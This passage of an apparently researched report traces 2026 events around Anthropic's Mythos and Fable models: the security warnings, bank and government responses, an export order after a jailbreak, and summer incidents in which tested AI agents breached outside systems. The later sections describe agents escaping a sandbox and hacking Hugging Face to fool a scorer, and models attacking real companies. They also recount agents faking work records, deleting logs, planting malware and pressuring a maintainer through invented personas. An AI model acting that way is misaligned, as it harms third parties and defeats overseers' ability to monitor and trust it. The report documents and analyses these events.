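The blog Flyingpenguin went further, calling the threat "ALL marketing" and Anthropic's partnership "regulatory capture", the charge Yann LeCun had made over the espionage report in November 2025. It pointed out that only $4 million of Anthropic's commitment was money, donated to open-source groups, while the other $100 million was free use of Anthropic's own product. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, five times the price of Opus 4.6. The blog also suspected a link with Anthropic's preparations for a possible stock market listing. Tom's Hardware's second article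 compared the announcement with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019.

These are good reasons to think that Anthropic benefited from the warning, but a commercial motive doesn't make a claim false. The value of a warning as evidence depends on how much more likely the company would be to issue it if it were true. In terms of odds:

odds after the warning = odds before it × (chance of a warning if true ÷ chance of a warning if false)

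Suppose a company would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if its model were a large advance, and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1.5, so someone who had thought both possibilities equally likely should, after a warning, put the chance of a large advance at 60 per cent. A stronger commercial motive to issue warnings moves the ratio closer to 1, and at 1 the warning is no evidence either way. The warning would be evidence against a large advance only if companies were more likely to issue one when their model wasn't a large advance.

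The question then has to be settled with other evidence, and there was far more of it than in 2019. OpenAI had reported no test of whether GPT-2 made misuse easier. Anthropic published test results and let a government institute examine the model. It also disclosed failures that a company writing only to sell the model would have left out. In one outside test, for example, the model couldn't find a new way out of a properly configured and fully updated sandbox. Flyingpenguin took this to mean that the model can't break into well-maintained systems at all. But in Anthropic's own benchmark, the model took full control of ten fully patched programs, so the failure applies only to that sandbox under that test's limits.

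Some of the blog's other accusations were also too strong. It claimed that Anthropic's researchers hadn't put their names to the "thousands", because the number wasn't in the system card. But Carlini and his colleagues had signed the technical post that contained the number and explained its basis. The blog also complained around 13 April, six days after the launch, that no partner had confirmed a specific finding. That was fair at the time, but Mozilla published its account the following week. By June, Cloudflare, Amazon and the security firm Palo Alto Networks had also described what the model could do. Those companies had received free use, and Palo Alto Networks based part of its praise on OpenAI's models as well, so their statements deserve less weight than AISI's.

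The charge applies more to the announcement's presentation than to its substance. The announcement gave the projected number without mentioning the 198 reviews, and it described the FFmpeg bug without mentioning its limited severity. Both omissions made the model sound more dangerous.

Newport proposed that people almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone verifies them independently. That rule is sensible for readers who have no decision to make, but a bank that has to protect its computers may not be able to wait two months for Epoch AI's review. Newport also didn't quite follow the rule himself. Before much independent evidence was available, he suggested that Mythos Preview might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks. The results on AISI's private ranges make this hard to believe.

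In his first response, *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus recommended a thread by Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity, as an explanation of why the danger was probably smaller than Anthropic suggested. But he also praised the company's restraint and passed on a friend's argument that the public needs government oversight if it can't separate real concern from advertising.

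### Practitioners and policymakers

*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a Reuters analysis that Insurance Journal published on 20 May, examined the gap between security specialists and governments. By then officials in several countries had met banks to discuss the model, and the White House was considering rules for new releases. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, told Reuters that there was "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". He considered the model a real technical advance but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about its effects outside tests.

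A vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos Preview said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years", which would mean the model added to an existing backlog. On this view, the difficult part was confirming the bugs, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this, since its reviewers had checked only 198 reports and software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws.

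The same researcher acknowledged that Mythos Preview could find more than earlier models with a weaker prompt, which lowers the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic had similarly reported in April that engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Anthony Grieco of Cisco, a launch partner, was more cautious. He told Reuters that organisations needed plenty of computing power and a good harness to get the most from the model, and compared an unprepared user to a cyclist put in a Formula One car.

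Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official who now works for the security firm Halcyon, added that most threats still didn't involve AI and that ransomware attacks already took less than an hour. Both points are reasons to keep paying for ordinary defences, but they don't show what would happen if attackers got the new model.

The headline's word "overstated" is a fair description of Friedman's prediction about every criminal and terrorist group. It is harder to justify for Anthropic's warning, which was about what would happen once such abilities spread. The quiet first month was little evidence about that, because Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations. Some sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, whose launch hadn't led to a catastrophe either. That was a slightly better test, but GPT-5.5 scored well below the stronger version of Mythos Preview at exploitation on Epoch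 AI's index, and attackers need time to build new methods around any model.

Reuters also mentioned a case that Google had announced on 11 May, in which a major cybercrime group used AI to discover a previously unknown flaw and planned to exploit it on a large scale. Google described it as the first of its kind. Epoch AI expected that if models like Mythos became widely available, the main practical consequence would be that software makers had to patch vulnerabilities much faster, or successful attacks would rise sharply.

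## April to July 2026: governments respond and access is cut and restored

Anthropic briefed senior US officials and industry figures on Claude Mythos Preview before announcing it on 7 April 2026, according to a source in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* traces Vice President JD Vance's growing concern to a White House briefing on the model. About a week before the release, Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies about the security of AI models, according to a CNBC story summarised in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026).

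### Banks, central banks and finance ministries

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest US banks at the Treasury and warned them about the model. The press learned of the meeting two days later. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) made it sound like an emergency, although according to the article many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event.

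The meeting took place on the same day as the announcement, so coverage of the announcement is very unlikely to have prompted it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell inferred that the meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection" of Anthropic's talks with the government, which fits the dates.

Officials elsewhere seem to have had less warning. In New York on 14 April, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that "you wake up to find" that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". According to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026), he thought this had happened the previous Friday. That was 10 April, three days after the announcement and one day after news of the Treasury meeting broke. Bailey may have been reacting to reports of American officials' alarm as much as to the model, though a passing remark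 is weak evidence of how he found out.

The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* later wrongly placed the Treasury meeting after Bailey's speech, so a reader would think that Bailey had prompted the official response.

Canada's finance ministry and central bank met bank executives on 10 April. The ministry confirmed that they discussed the model, but this does not show whether the model was the reason for the meeting.

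The following week, Mythos Preview dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Until shortly before, most policymakers had expected to talk about war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, according to *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026), a *Financial Times* report in The Irish Times. The news had clearly changed the agenda, but officials were also hearing from one another. Dan Katz, the IMF's deputy head and Bessent's former chief of staff, expected the subject to be essential for months.

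Few of the Europeans could check the claims about the model, because most of their regulators had not been able to test it. An executive at a large European bank said the matter was serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was "too early to know".

Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that on 22 April a group of financial institutions convened by the Bank of England concluded that the industry was "prepared". On 15 May, the date given in CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority warned that frontier models' cyber abilities already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner. Their joint statement, which the FCA published, gives no test result for that comparison. AISI had released its retest of Mythos Preview two days earlier, but the ranges it used had no active defenders. The authorities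 told firms to fix flaws faster and watch their suppliers more closely, but added no new requirements.

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a group of global regulators, and asked Anthropic to brief its members on what the model had found. In a letter that August, the FSB (2026) warned G20 finance ministers that frontier AI might change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk.

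In one case, an official did respond directly to a newspaper. After the *Daily Mail* printed an article calling the Bank of England's cyber defences unsophisticated, the Bank's governor called this "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous" in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (Bailey, 2026). He then repeated the Bank's existing call for countries to coordinate tests of frontier models before wider release.

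### An executive order and several phone calls

President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day back in office. By late April 2026, however, the White House's cyber office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. One of the two sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said the plan was in the works before Mythos Preview came out. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* explains the administration's change of direction more simply: "What changed? Mythos." The model probably sped up the change, but at least one plan seems to have been older.

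On 30 April, the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for approved users, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The government had not yet published any rules for limiting access to the model.

Four days later the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering government oversight of AI models before their public release. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) relayed the report. In a passage that Demystify quotes, the *Times* wrote that officials feared "political repercussions" if a devastating AI-enabled attack occurred. If so, they were partly responding to the coverage such an attack might receive, and counting past stories would not detect that influence.

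The Commerce Department then announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the planned vetting to approving a new drug.

The White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an AI executive order on 21 May, then cancelled the ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes this to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had already left his post as White House AI adviser. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, point out that a few calls were enough to stop the order,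 even though the draft disclaimed any mandatory authority.

Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners with officials. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

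Just Security points out that the 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, and that some press reports mistakenly described it as a review before release to the public. The order sets no deadline for releasing the model to everyone else.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Amazon's warning

On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Anybody could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

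Fable 5's main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and answers. When one detects a request about hacking, for example, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's launch post said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that only slightly succeeded would unlock only those requests. An outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic warned that it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks completely.

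Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sells access to Anthropic's models, then got Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) collects press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. One unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would not discuss it.

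At 5.21 pm Eastern time the next day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a government licence before any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, could access either version, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

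The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched both versions off for everyone that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Headlines about the White House "shutting down" the model conflated the government's order with Anthropic's decision to switch it off for everyone, since Lutnick's letter left American citizens free to use it.

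The two sides disagree about what came before the letter. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes' notice and had not previously heard of a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true, because Politico reported several calls in which Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Semafor also reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used it. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

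### Was the bypass narrow?

On the day of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It did not think a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and warned that applying the same standard elsewhere would halt nearly all new frontier models.

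At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But every other model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities.

If those tests are accurate, an attacker would have gained nothing from the answers Amazon obtained. But the tests don't show whether the same method would have worked on harder tasks, which is presumably what worried officials. To find out, someone would have to try the method on tasks that Fable 5's underlying model can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic stated that the bypass had exposed no abilities unique to the new model, but its post includes no results from such a test. Amazon's report is not public,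 so outsiders can't judge whether the method would have worked on those tasks.

Some journalists reported a disputed claim as fact. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* stated that the researchers had found a way to reach the Mythos model's underlying cyber capabilities, although Anthropic disputed this. The article was more careful about the alleged Chinese link, noting that the claim came only from anonymous sources.

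In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026), but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers had tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts could both be true, since strong safeguards can still fall short of what a government wants. CAISI's own assessment would help to explain the order.

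The legal basis was also unclear. Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell one company privately that it needs a licence. He cited a rule on military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether answering a question over the internet counts as exporting a model, because the user never receives its weights or code. A customer sued on 23 June, partly on that ground.

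### How far the press can explain the order

The immediate trigger for the order was a private report from one company to the government, which the public heard about only afterwards. Coverage of Fable 5 can't explain why officials acted on 12 June rather than on the day of its release. At most, two months of stories about Mythos Preview had made officials more willing to believe that a flaw in its successor's safeguards was an emergency.

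Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic's own publicity. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as writing that if a company describes its product "as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026) offers some support for this. The law firm considered the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented, but thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis in the public record.

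Another possible explanation is political. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to agree that the Pentagon could use them for any lawful purpose. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, couldn't tell whether the export order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Journalists can report these possible motives, but they would need the officials' messages and risk evaluation to establish which mattered.

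### The terms for restoring access

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that one earlier concern was that a partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China. This concern could explain why the order covered Mythos 5 at all, since the bypass defeated Fable 5's safeguards and approved users of Mythos 5 already had a version without many of those safeguards.

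Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, its threat reports before publication, and computing power for government tests. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick publicly explained the decision by saying the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Outsiders could learn little from this about what had been wrong.

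Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users soon complained about restricted coding tasks and refusals to answer basic questions in biology.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic also began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It proposed four criteria:

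- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily other people could find the method

The comparison with existing tools applies the marginal-risk test. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on that comparison and on the number of tasks. A shared scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June, though the companies drafting it make products that it will be used to assess.

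### Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In April, about a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI had offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to approved security companies, organisations and researchers. The company had trained the model further for security work and given it fewer restrictions.

| Model | Released | Who could use it at first | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Glasswing partners and other selected organisations | Anthropic; the administration blocked an expansion |
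| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Mid-April | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Everyone, with strong safeguards | Anthropic, until the export order |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Glasswing partners | Anthropic, then the Commerce Department |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | A short list of partners | OpenAI, at the government's request |

In April OpenAI limited access to a specialised version with fewer safeguards, while Anthropic withheld a general-purpose model entirely, including from people who wanted it for biology or accounting. By June Anthropic had moved to an arrangement like OpenAI's, with a guarded version for the public and a less guarded one for approved defenders. This let far more people benefit from the model but made the safeguards much more important, so a report of a jailbreak had consequences that it couldn't have had in April.

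According to DW, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, and a wider release came in July. Nobody had reported a jailbreak of the model beforehand. By then, officials were influencing who got a leading model first without issuing a formal order. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime". Kessler told the House that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

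### The argument for restricting access

The case for keeping a model from the public for a time depends on four premises:

1. The model can do something seriously harmful.
2. Attackers have no equally good alternative.
3. Wider release would help them do it.
4. Delay would help defenders more than it helps attackers.

There was good evidence in April of Mythos Preview's abilities, particularly in writing exploits. It did lead other models, but only briefly. By early May, Axios was reporting that GPT-5.5 matched it, though this was true only of the early version.

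Whether release would help attackers depends on what other obstacles they face. Practitioners told Insurance Journal that access to such a model wouldn't immediately let attackers do hacking they couldn't do before, and that the computing power it needed limited who could use it. One expected that barrier to fall quickly. In June, Fable 5's safeguards were another obstacle, and Anthropic kept users' data for 30 days to help detect attacks that got past them.

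The value of delay depends on how quickly defenders use it. Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws and software makers can fix 150 a month. If attackers get an equally good model after four months, 400 flaws will still be open, but if they get it after seven, all will be fixed. AISI found lags of roughly these lengths between open models and the frontier. If wider access for defenders raised the rate to 250 fixes a month, four months would be enough to fix every flaw. The example assumes that attackers find none of the flaws earlier with weaker tools, so it overstates the benefit of delay.

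**Open models catch up.** Critics say that a restriction is pointless if anyone can soon download a similar model. Girnus noted that earlier software export controls, such as those on encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed. Supporters can reply that defenders may use the delay to fix software. That is a fair reply if the restriction has a planned end, but a poor one if it is permanent. It also implies that the people who can fix the most software should get access first.

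The June order instead cut off defenders along with everyone else. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden loss of both versions weakened allies' cyber defences. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Even before the order, European bank supervisors had to assess a threat to their banks from a model they couldn't run. The usual answer is to approve more defenders, though each additional user adds to the risk of a leak. Anthropic planned a programme to which security organisations could apply, but the June list of approved institutions was entirely American.

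**Large companies gain.** Glasswing's partners, including JPMorgan Chase, could repair their systems while smaller rivals waited. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns of regulatory capture that would let only a few models through, and discloses that a colleague sits on Amazon's board. Just Security adds that trusted partners might keep their privileged access indefinitely. The June executive order does tell agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Published criteria and a fixed end date would answer the objection better, because they would limit the advantage no matter how the government chose the partners.

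The objection about evidence is harder to answer. Anthropic reported its model's abilities and judged the severity of the jailbreak itself. Amazon, which reported the bypass, is Anthropic's partner and also builds AI models, and the administration was in a legal dispute with Anthropic. Supporters of restrictions can point to AISI and CAISI, which have no product to sell. AISI publishes many of its results, but in the June episode the public learned CAISI's opinion of the safeguards only from Anthropic. The new US benchmarks will be classified. A government can reasonably keep the details of an attack secret, but it could still publish the level of ability it tested for, the model's result and its own reasons for a restriction.

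The argument was stronger for Mythos Preview in April than for the order in June. In April nobody had safeguards that Anthropic trusted, and most of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. The only public evidence for the June order concerns answers that weaker models could also give. Officials may have had more evidence, and they had to decide within about a day of a warning from a company that both sides trusted. But Anthropic could have withdrawn Fable 5 at any time, so there was less need to act before checking the report.

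## July to September 2026: AI agents breach outside systems and extinction warnings fill the news

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, governments had spent three months arguing over who could use the strongest models. During the rest of the summer, the public learned that such models had broken into outside companies' computers while the models' developers were testing them. No criminal or spy had directed the attacks. The breaches made headlines and showed what the models could do against real systems, which most earlier tests had only simulated.

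### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a newer exploit-writing benchmark, with some safeguards turned off. The test environment was meant to be sealed off from the internet, but the models used a previously unknown flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

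OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" but didn't give the number of agents or mention any earlier problems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff told a security conference on 5 August that agents had begun leaving notes for one another in May. The fullest figures came on 26 August, in a technical report from OpenAI and a separate investigation by two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

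*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

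OpenAI wrote in its first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The later report dates that discovery to 19 July, six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in publicly. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff who investigated found the agents' message board but advised that the test could continue. In early July OpenAI took the affected software offline, repaired it and resumed testing. By the next day, agents had set up a new board. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

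OpenAI had said in July that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, however, within hours of setting up the board the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks, and they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical.

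The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which limited their investigation mostly to the week of 7 to 13 July and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their report is the best evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but it doesn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the events in May.

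### From two agents to thousands

At the end of July, Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* reported that OpenAI had said "two of its autonomous agents went rogue". OpenAI had named two models, not two agents. The reporter may have confused models with agents, but a developer can run one model as hundreds of agents at once. The Washington Examiner corrected this impression on 27 August in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

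Some later coverage instead overstated what the agents did. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that "thousands" of agents collaborated on the message board, but only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched in the test used it. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* gave the right number but described a "cover-up". Agents did try to falsify the records of their work, and about 7 per cent of the records that the investigators studied contained small, successful fakes. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

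OpenAI was mostly responsible for the understatement in July, since reporters could not count the agents themselves. But reporters could have asked for a number, and reporting that it was unknown would have held up better than reporting that there were two agents.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag tasks. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the tests, had left the internet connection open.

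In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into a third company but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation. The company was cautiously optimistic, partly because the newest model had decided to stop.

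On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It had found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It also decided that what Claude wrote did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, after editing the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly went ahead, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

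When researchers restarted the newest model in the same way, it continued the attack in most cases. This also weakened the earlier optimism about that model, since it may have stopped in the original run by luck. According to the September summary, Opus 4.7 had also deleted records, which Anthropic left out of its July description of that incident.

Anthropic then built a simulated task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a separate simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so neither result shows how often they would do the same to a real company. There was still no independent evidence in September. METR had agreed to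 investigate, but TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that Anthropic had refused to give Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before its release.

### Meta and Google

Irregular also built the tests in which models from Meta and Google broke into other companies. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed the breach and attributed it to an error by its testing partner, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026).

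Google had known since July that its Gemini model broke into three companies in May. Willison noted that Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. Without the newspaper's question, the public record would have contained no Google case, and a reader might have concluded that Gemini was safer.

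### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI had a similar problem in its own laboratory. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge by seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

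In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but warned that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent), and the other five models took none in their 44 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The results show that agents can act this way, but they are a poor guide to how often it would happen elsewhere.

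AISI accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think the task had no legitimate solution. Impossible tasks also preceded the Hugging Face attack, so they may make this behaviour more likely. But some of AISI's agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks can't be the whole cause.

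### "Rogue", "escaped" and "autonomous"

Reporters used all three words freely that summer. Whether the words were accurate depends on what the testers had asked the agents to do and what the agents did beyond that.

| Tester or developer | The task | What agents did unasked | How they reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Write exploits in a closed environment | Joined forces to cheat; broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems | Broke out through an unknown flaw |
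| Anthropic | Capture-the-flag tasks with fictional targets | Attacked real organisations | A set-up error left the connection open |
| Meta | Complete a cybersecurity test | Breached a company and changed its systems | A set-up error left the connection open |
| AISI | Solve a cyber range, using the internet to fetch tools | Deceived real people and tried to plant malicious code | AISI allowed it |

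"Escaped" is accurate only for OpenAI's agents. Chan's headline, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026), contradicts Anthropic's account, in which the models went through a connection that people had left open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) described the same disclosure correctly. Chan's headline was right that two of the companies hadn't noticed, which is arguably worse news for other companies than an escape.

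"Rogue" can mean that an agent does things nobody authorised, or that it has turned against its makers and is pursuing aims of its own. The incidents fit the first meaning. DW reported that OpenAI had said its models "went rogue", but the word doesn't appear in the company's announcement. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier says he prefers the term "genie behavior". That term suits Anthropic's cases, in which the company found no goals beyond the assigned task. It suits OpenAI's less well, because some agents there risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which nobody had asked them to do.

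The agents were autonomous in the sense that they chose and carried out hundreds of steps without a person directing them, though people set the goal. In Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?*, Antonino Vaccaro of IESE Business School warns against the word "autonomous" because AI models don't form intentions as people do. His caution is reasonable, but the article understates how much the agents did on their own. It states that researchers had deliberately given the models what they needed and that no model had decided to attack random targets. But OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, and Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 real targets when it couldn't reach its fictional one. Supervision wasn't close either, since Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours and the company discovered them only by searching old records.

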